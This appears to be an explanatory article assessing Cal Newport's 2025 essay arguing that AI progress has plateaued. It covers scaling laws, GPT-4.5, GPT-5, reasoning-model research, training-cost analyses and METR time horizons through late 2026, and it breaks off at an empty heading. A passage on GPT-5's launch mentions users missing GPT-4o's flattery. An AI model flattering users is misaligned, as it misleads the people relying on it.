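# Cal Newport's "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the argument that AI progress has levelled off

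## What the essay argued

On 12 August 2025, *The New Yorker* published Cal Newport's essay "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Newport is a computer science professor at Georgetown University and a contributing writer for the magazine, and general readers mostly know him for books about attention, such as *Deep Work* (2016). Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released its new model GPT-5, which many users found a letdown.

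Newport was responding to very large predictions about AI, several of which he picks out in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post summarising the essay for his own readers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". Newport asked whether the AI people already had might instead be about as good as it would get for a while. His case for this, the plateau argument, rests on a distinction between two stages of training.

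### The terms

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. Engineers give the model the start of a real text, have it predict the next word, and adjust its internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the word that actually followed. They repeat this across a huge body of writing. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A scaling law is an observed relationship between loss and the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws in 2020. These are power laws, under which each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more computing power than the last.

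Post-training refines a pre-trained model, often for particular kinds of task. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. Developers use this to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per question.

Newport uses "post-training" more broadly than most engineers would. In *AI CEOs Keep Talking… But Should We Believe Them?*, a podcast episode about the essay from late August 2025, he explains that he used the term for both extra training and methods that leave the model unchanged but use more computation when someone asks it a question. These methods include giving the model longer on hard problems, or asking it several times and keeping the most common answer. Newport's term therefore covers nearly everything the industry did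 after GPT-4 apart from building bigger models, and he judges it all together.

### The argument in five steps

Newport tells much the same story in the blog post and the podcast as in the essay, and it comes apart into five claims.

1. Making models bigger, and training them on more text, produced the leaps to GPT-3 and then GPT-4. Newport's evidence is the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, together with his reading that both models landed where its curves predicted.
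2. After GPT-4 the same method brought smaller returns. He cites reports of disappointing large models at OpenAI (code-named Orion), at Meta and at Elon Musk's company xAI.
3. From about the autumn of 2024 companies turned to post-training instead. He points to the string of oddly named models that followed, such as o1 and o3-mini-high, and to a talk in which Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, presented post-training and extra computation at answering time as two new scaling laws.
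4. Post-training brings narrower gains than pre-training did. Newport contrasts GPT-4, whose new abilities in coding and mathematics users could see for themselves, with OpenAI's announcement page for GPT-5, on which he counted 26 charts of benchmark results (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models).
5. AI may therefore improve only gradually for some years. Newport offers no separate evidence for this; he infers it from the earlier claims, on the assumption that no better method turns up soon.

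The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim. A reader can accept that larger pre-training runs had begun to give disappointing results, and that companies changed their approach because of this, but still expect fast progress if the new approach works about as well as the old one did.

On the podcast, Newport explains his doubts about post-training. Reinforcement learning needs questions with known answers. These are easy to produce in programming, where a computer can check whether code compiles and works, and in some mathematics. He therefore grants that models have made real jumps in both, but expects less elsewhere. He also distrusts benchmark scores, because a company that can tune a model towards particular tasks can tune it towards whatever the tests measure. He accepts that letting a model compute longer on each question improves its answers, but thinks the cost makes this impractical.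 These are fair grounds for caution, but they are mostly arguments about what post-training should be able to do, and reasoning models had been on sale for less than a year when he made them.

The essay explains pre-training and post-training to lay readers by comparing models to cars. Pre-training builds the car and post-training tunes it. GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car; when the next car in the series failed to appear, the engineers became mechanics and worked on the cars they already had. Newport allows that tuning can make a Toyota Camry much more useful, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, quoted that line with delight and wished he had coined the metaphor himself. The metaphor explains well which stage comes first, but as an argument it assumes that a pre-trained model limits post-training as a Camry's engine and chassis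 limit a mechanic. That was the point in dispute, since nobody in August 2025 had established how far reinforcement learning could take a given pre-trained model.

### The forecast and its conditions

Newport closes the essay by predicting that AI tools will make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years. Many people will use them regularly but for limited purposes, such as looking things up, summarising a report or drafting an event agenda, where the work is tedious. He expects programming and academia to change dramatically. A minority of occupations, such as voice acting and writing social media copy, might more or less disappear. The job market as a whole may escape massive disruption, and talk of superintelligence may come to seem unserious.

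Despite its title, the essay allowed for a fair amount of change. Newport soon returned to programming in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, where he called the speed with which AI coding agents spread through the software industry "stunning". He then reported the second thoughts of a senior engineer whose AI-generated features had crashed his company's product.

Newport makes the forecast conditional on the view of sceptics such as Marcus, introducing it with "If this more moderate view of AI is right", and he qualifies the more contentious predictions, about jobs and superintelligence, with "might" or "may". The forecast also applies only for a limited time. On the podcast he reports Marcus's opinion that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can, might arrive in the 2030s once researchers combine language models with other techniques.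 Newport himself guesses that powerful AI will come piecemeal, as many separate systems that each master one thing after a lot of custom work. He wants people to use the extra time to think about regulation, economics and ethics.

One reader commenting under the blog post still thought the title claimed too much. The reader wrote that language models might stall, but that "AI" covers far more than language models, and that human brains are proof that much better is possible. Newport concedes most of this in his remarks about the longer term, so the remaining dispute is about the next several years.

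Newport was less guarded when he spoke about the essay. Right after reading the forecast aloud on the podcast, he said he thought it was the more likely outcome, and he called ideas like superintelligence "completely unserious" on the current technological path. He went further in an interview on NPR's *All Things Considered* on 23 August 2025, saying that the idea that a bigger model with longer training would be much smarter had "stopped working across the board". According to the transcript, WGLT's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*, he also denied that there was any route in the near future to the job losses Amodei had described. He thought this was good news for anyone worried about the next five years, and called the farther future "a different question".

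In the blog post, Newport had written of "diminishing returns", which is a weaker claim than "stopped working". A single large new model that clearly beat its smaller predecessors would refute the stronger claim, but it would not refute the weaker one if the improvement had taken far more resources than earlier improvements of the same size.

His dates also vary. In the radio interview, he says people first noticed the trouble around late 2023 or early 2024. On the podcast, he says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still promising his staff a significantly better model in the spring of 2024, and the disappointment became clear only that autumn.

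### Gary Marcus and the case against scaling

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought, had been making a version of this argument for more than three years, including in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He wrote that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, and that predicting words well "is not tantamount to" the comprehension that real AI would need. He also called scaling laws "mere observations" that, unlike the law of gravity, might not hold forever. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed.

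He thought the limits of scaling might already be visible. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had shown that scaling was beginning to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He especially liked to cite absurd mistakes as evidence. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drank it and died.

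Marcus's solution was a hybrid, which he now calls neurosymbolic AI. It would combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. Such a rule works on any case that fits it, even one that looks very different from earlier cases. He pointed to a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

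The essay made Marcus a target for critics, including Altman, who wrote that he wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus had suggested in March 2022 that returns might already be diminishing, but a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which Newport counts as one of the two great leaps that scaling produced. On Newport's account, then, the suggestion came at least one model too early. Marcus has since said that he wrote the essay too soon, though he meant that the world was not ready to hear it.

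By late 2024 people inside the industry were saying similar things. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on models "hitting the same ceiling" and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that scaling laws are empirical observations, not physical laws. Marcus concluded that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He expected that giving models more computing time per question would help for a while on some kinds of problem, but he doubted that it would rescue the industry. His first reason was that companies kept demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified data. His second was that the newest systems still stated falsehoods with confidence and cost a lot to run. The first reason is close to the fourth step of Newport's argument, which Newport published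 six months later.

When GPT-5 came out, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*. He said it was barely better than a rival that xAI had released the month before, and worse on at least one benchmark. He conceded that it was "not a terrible model" and mentioned that he had used it for about an hour. He traced its errors to neural networks' poor performance on problems that differ from their training examples, a weakness he had been describing since 1998, and cited recent papers from Apple and Arizona State University in support. Others rated the model more highly. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "phenomenal". The newsletter itself judged GPT-5 a solid model, and said its reception varied so much partly because OpenAI had folded several models into one product.

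Newport takes a good deal from Marcus. He repeats Marcus's verdict on GPT-5, relays his remark that business customers were not finding the 2025 models much more useful, and writes that after GPT-5's launch the views of critics like Marcus "seem increasingly moderate". Marcus says the essay's ending also echoes his 2022 point that scaling was never a physical law.

Even so, Marcus and Newport make different arguments. Marcus thinks language models will not generalise reliably at any size. Newport argues that progress has slowed because the method that produced the big leaps has become less effective and its replacement is slower. Language models could keep improving quickly for years, by reinforcement learning or some other means, and still not generalise reliably. Newport's forecast would then be wrong, but much of Marcus's argument would survive.

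## Evidence from scaling laws and large training runs

### The 2020 formula

Newport's case starts from a formula that he never writes out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured each model's loss on pages it had not seen. When a model was the right size for the budget and had plenty of text to learn from, its loss L depended on computing power C like this:

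$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

C_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. They found similar formulas for the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095.

These exponents are so small that ten times the computing power cuts loss by only about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

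Newport gets the shape of the power law backwards when he describes it as "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick". A hockey stick runs flat and then shoots up, while loss, plotted against computing power on ordinary axes, drops steeply and then flattens out. The computing power needed for each further gain does follow a hockey-stick curve. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of "diminishing returns with increasing scale". The law therefore predicts shrinking gains, so they cannot by themselves show that it has failed.

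Newport may have meant abilities, which could improve suddenly even as loss falls gradually. Kaplan and colleagues raised that possibility but left it to later research to determine whether lower loss makes models better at useful tasks.

Newport also writes that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2. It was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion. The mistake may come from OpenAI's description of GPT-3 as ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. It matters because it understates how much larger the model had to be to achieve GPT-3's improvement, which makes a later tenfold increase that brought less improvement look like a failure.

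The formula also could not hold indefinitely, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so loss cannot fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their trends would start to contradict each other at a little under 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Newport therefore can't be quite right that GPT-4 landed on the 2020 curve. OpenAI did report predicting GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, but it used a newly fitted curve, with an added constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove.

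### Loss and ability

Newport writes near the end of the essay that the scaling laws "worked until they didn't". This could mean that loss stopped following the predicted curves, or that loss kept falling but the models stopped becoming noticeably more capable. Newport doesn't distinguish between the two, and all his evidence is about capability.

Newport could hardly have had evidence about loss, because AI companies rarely publish it. One of the few public hints pointed against his argument. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation with the OpenAI team behind that model, quotes the team as saying that test loss "scales predictably".

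In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses back to GPT-3.5. He wanted rival companies to agree on a limit that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "took some consideration", since the figures help competitors. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

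OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The first two losses in the table come from Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026). The later losses come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and appear beside Anthropic's internal index, a single score for a model's overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Released | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
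|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The slowdown Newport noticed was real, in that the loss of the models behind OpenAI's main products barely changed in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. But GPT-4.5, the one much bigger model of the period, had a lower loss, and later models lowered it much further. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. Loss fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to that point as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing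 proposal*, see "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so" in the curve.

Outsiders still can't tell whether loss followed a scaling law, because Pachocki plotted it against time, not against the computing power used to train each model. GPT-4.5's loss was about 4% lower than GPT-4's, for roughly ten times the computing power. That is a smaller drop than the 11% in the worked example, but the two aren't comparable, because the 2020 exponent describes loss on web pages and does not carry over to OpenAI's code. These losses also can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, since each company tests on its own code. A company can also change its measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.

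The index's ability scores support Newport less than he might have hoped. GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, so its lower loss did come with more ability. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same pre-trained model or very similar ones, and it scored higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Post-training, which Newport considered the weaker method, was producing the larger gains. Newport could fairly answer that the index comes from an AI company and depends on the kind of test he distrusts.

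### Orion and Grok 3

Newport's main example is Orion, an OpenAI model. He quotes a November 2024 report in The Information that Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. He doesn't mention that OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5, although Sam Altman said they were the same model when he announced it.

GPT-4.5 was numbered as a half step, which helps to explain the disappointment. The GPT-4.5 team said that OpenAI used each whole number to stand for a hundredfold increase in computing power. GPT-4 had taken about 70 times as much as GPT-3, by Ord's figures, and GPT-4.5 took only about ten times as much as GPT-4, so scaling laws gave reason to expect a smaller jump.

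*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4. It uses the eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Because they came out so close together, differences between them should mostly reflect size rather than better methods. The paper applies their trend to GPT-4 to predict the benchmark scores of a model with ten times as much pre-training, and GPT-4.5 met or beat those predictions. This is a decent test, though it assumes that OpenAI's models improve with size at the same rate as Meta's.

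This does not make GPT-4.5 a success, because it could have matched the trend exactly and still have been a poor use of money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

Newport's account of Grok 3 is harder to interpret. He says that xAI trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with many times the computing power used for GPT-4, and that it failed to beat its competitors by much. But the competitors had different data, different methods and more experience with post-training. Comparing Grok 3 with xAI's Grok 2 would better show the effect of the extra computing power, but Newport doesn't do this. His example does show that using the most computing power for pre-training was no longer enough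 to produce the clear leader.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but the launch went badly. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), lists usage limits, missing features and a broken router, the software that decides which version of the model answers. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models, and many users missed GPT-4o's flattery. Mowshowitz agreed with the critics that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4o and o3 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that OpenAI had oversold the improvement. But he thought they were wrong to treat GPT-5 as a test of scaling.

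Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supports Newport's argument. Every earlier GPT model took more computing power to train than the one before it, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. To continue the earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

Altman gave a similar explanation. He said OpenAI was short of chips, and although "we could go make another giant model", many people who wanted to use it would have been disappointed. The company therefore aimed for a smart model that was also cheap to run. Altman had an obvious interest in presenting a disappointing product as a deliberate choice, but Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with his account.

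Mowshowitz also argues that GPT-5 looked like a small advance because o1 and o3 had "already covered a lot of ground" since GPT-4, and that the gain over GPT-4 itself was large. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

A smaller training run cannot show what a larger one would have achieved, so this is a good answer to Newport's stronger claim, made on the radio, that scaling had stopped working. It is a weaker answer to his written claim about diminishing returns, because Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to post-training having become a better use of money. In a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could reach similar performance on top of only $20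 million of pre-training. Newport gives much the same reason for the switch to post-training, but he expected it to deliver less, whereas in Epoch AI's illustration it delivers similar performance for about a tenth of the total price.

### Pre-training after GPT-5

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, three months after the essay. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's improvement to better pre-training and post-training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He was promoting his own company's model, and he did not say how much computing power was used to train it. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training had stopped working.

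Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more computing power than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that expanding post-training had taken little computing power only because post-training started so small. At the rate it was growing, post-training would soon use as much as pre-training, and companies would have to increase the total to keep improving their models. OpenAI's published losses cover models up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026. The losses fall steeply, which is consistent with larger training runs but also with better methods at the same size.

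The same uncertainty applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of a "large increase in capabilities". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected that larger or better pre-training explained much of the advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports his guess that the model took around 10^27 FLOP to train, along with leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models.

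Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling work with Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, has since cast doubt on that guess. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. Unless Mythos was an exception, Greenblatt's figure was at least ten times too high.

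McCandlish's ceiling is only about five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If he is right, Anthropic's gains in 2026 owed much less to size than outsiders had assumed. Newport's car metaphor barely accounts for this, since his engineers either build a bigger car or tune an old one, but engineers can also learn to build a better car for the same money. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. After three years, a training run of unchanged size would match one 27 times larger. Anthropic's latest unreleased model, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

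The 2026 models refute the idea that pre-training had stopped producing gains, but they don't show that size alone produced the new ones. Newport's narrower point, that making the old kind of model bigger no longer improved it enough to justify the expense, holds up fairly well.

### Ord's case about costs

*The Scaling Paradox*, by Ord, provides the best later support for diminishing returns. Ord rearranges the 2020 formula to show how much computing power each improvement requires. If accuracy is the inverse of loss, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, which computer scientists would normally call intractable. He grants that companies have made impressive progress over time by finding vastly more resources each year. He thinks this may have been worth it, because the practical value of a better model could rise much faster than its measured accuracy.

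Reasoning models moved some of the expense from training to use. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and compared the two models at the older one's usual length. The gap there shows what reinforcement learning added directly, and the rest of the gain came from longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the direct gain was 6 percentage points and longer answers added another 28, or 82% of the improvement. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the improvement on a science benchmark and 92% on a test modelled on a mathematics competition. They could be up to 30 times as long, and the company pays for that length every time someone asks a question.

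In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning "scales surprisingly poorly" and that progress from added computing power would slow. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he then used a chart from the evaluation group METR to work out how much AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, cost per hour of equivalent human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, about the same as a software engineer. On the longest tasks within its range, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but warns that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

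Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes how long those answers stay expensive. Ord looked at models that were the best available at release, and the price of matching any given model then falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also finds Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because he read much of it off an OpenAI chart with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods may have improved the returns since then.

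Ord is probably right that the newest abilities are expensive, and this supports Newport's doubts about letting models compute for longer. But if the cost of a task falls from $50,000 today to $5,000 next year and $500 the year after, as in Epoch AI's most hopeful example, the high price delays the use of a new ability by a year or two and does little to stop models from improving.

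## Evidence from puzzles, benchmarks and proofs

The plateau argument depends on post-training being a weaker method than pre-training was. Reasoning models are the best test of this claim because they produced much of the progress that critics cite against Newport.

### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

Developers start with a pre-trained model and many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. In a common procedure, they then repeat four steps.

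1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, writing out its working each time. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
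4. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the above-average attempts more likely, working included, and the others less likely.

This training makes any habit that tends to precede right answers more common, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, without anyone having to write out solutions for the model to copy. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, however, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Newport's car metaphor therefore has some basis here, since the pre-trained model must succeed occasionally before this training can build on it. But that limit can move, because a model that has improved on moderately hard problems will start to solve a few harder ones.

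Longer working helps because a model writes one token at a time and bases each one on everything written so far. Newport (2026) gives much the same explanation in *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, a podcast episode from May, where he says that thinking out loud takes more computation but makes a good answer more likely. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers in a single step is hard, but a model that writes down the partial products only has to do a little at each step and may detect a mistake along the way.

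Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. Both got the same total number of tokens, so the ordinary versions could make more attempts. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the two did about equally well. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning models did better, and their lead grew on the 2025 problems. Reasoning may help most on harder problems. It may also be that fewer of the 2025 problems had leaked into the training data, which would explain why models did worse on them than on the 2024 problems, although people did better.

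### Apple's puzzles

Newport's essay cites the Apple researchers' result. To avoid leaked problems, the researchers used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes a minimum of 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty.

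On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest both scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using reasoning, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

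A published reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the tests could not "distinguish reasoning from typing". Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that models can detect their output limits to some extent and may cut answers short because of them. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a short program that generates the moves.

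Apple's revised paper drops the largest river-crossing puzzles and towers of more than 12 disks, so the critics were right about part of the design. But output limits don't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and models also failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. A small, constant error rate doesn't explain the results well either. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish the 255-move, eight-disk solution in only 8% of attempts, but it would also fail about a quarter of the 31-move towers, which Claude almost always solved.

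Shojaee and colleagues therefore probably found a real weakness. But it is weak evidence for a plateau, because they tested models from early 2025 and did not measure how fast models were improving. The reasoning models they tested could also solve harder puzzles than the ordinary versions could, which counts in favour of post-training. The researchers barred the models from writing and running code, arguing that a mathematics teacher may likewise want to see a student integrate by hand. That restriction is sensible for studying reasoning, but it makes the results less useful for forecasting what AI products will do, since those products can run code.

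### The "brittle mirage"

The other paper Newport cites, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), comes from Arizona State University. The researchers devised artificial problems that apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The researchers trained models on worked examples and then tested them on problems that differed from the examples in controlled ways.

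Zhao and colleagues' models scored 100% on problems of the kind they had trained on. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth scored 0.01%. Their written steps in that test were right, but their final answers were almost always wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. The researchers concluded that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data.

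The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. But the current version of the paper also reports similar patterns in two existing models, of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, after further training on the letter problems, so how the models were trained is a bigger objection than their size. A model that has only seen a few kinds of letter puzzle has had little chance to learn that operations can combine freely, whereas a commercial model has read a great deal of mathematics and code. The models also learned by imitating worked examples, so the main experiments don't test reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which is the method in dispute.

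The models quickly learned to solve the new kind of problem when the researchers added it to further training, even though it made up only about 0.015% of the data. This result, which has had less attention, fits Newport's view that post-training improves skills one at a time, but it also suggests that adding a skill can take very little data.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a better test of the plateau argument, because METR applies it to each new generation of models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates them. It then has each model attempt every task about six times and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula, which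 can be written as:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time t, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. At 80% success, tdo put GPT-5's horizon at only 25 minutes. With both GPT-5 figures, the formula gives the model about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

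Both sides could cite Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025). He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, but thought a one-time boost from o3 might account for the faster rate. He also wrote that large increases in reinforcement learning, and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had not produced "any very large jumps". He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, and he roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. He still read the year's results as evidence against a plateau soon after GPT-4.

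Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that would have given a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Model | Figure published | 50% horizon | Source |
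|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 53 min | Newport |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 h | Newport |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

METR changed both its tasks and its calculations, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The later figures are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only about 230 tasks at the time, none longer than 30 hours. Without the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been about 7 hours instead of 12. Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Even so, by March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster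 who now works at METR, thought her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

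But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made some of the earlier growth easier to achieve, but all the models in the table already had 50% horizons longer than 30 minutes.

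### Newport's answer

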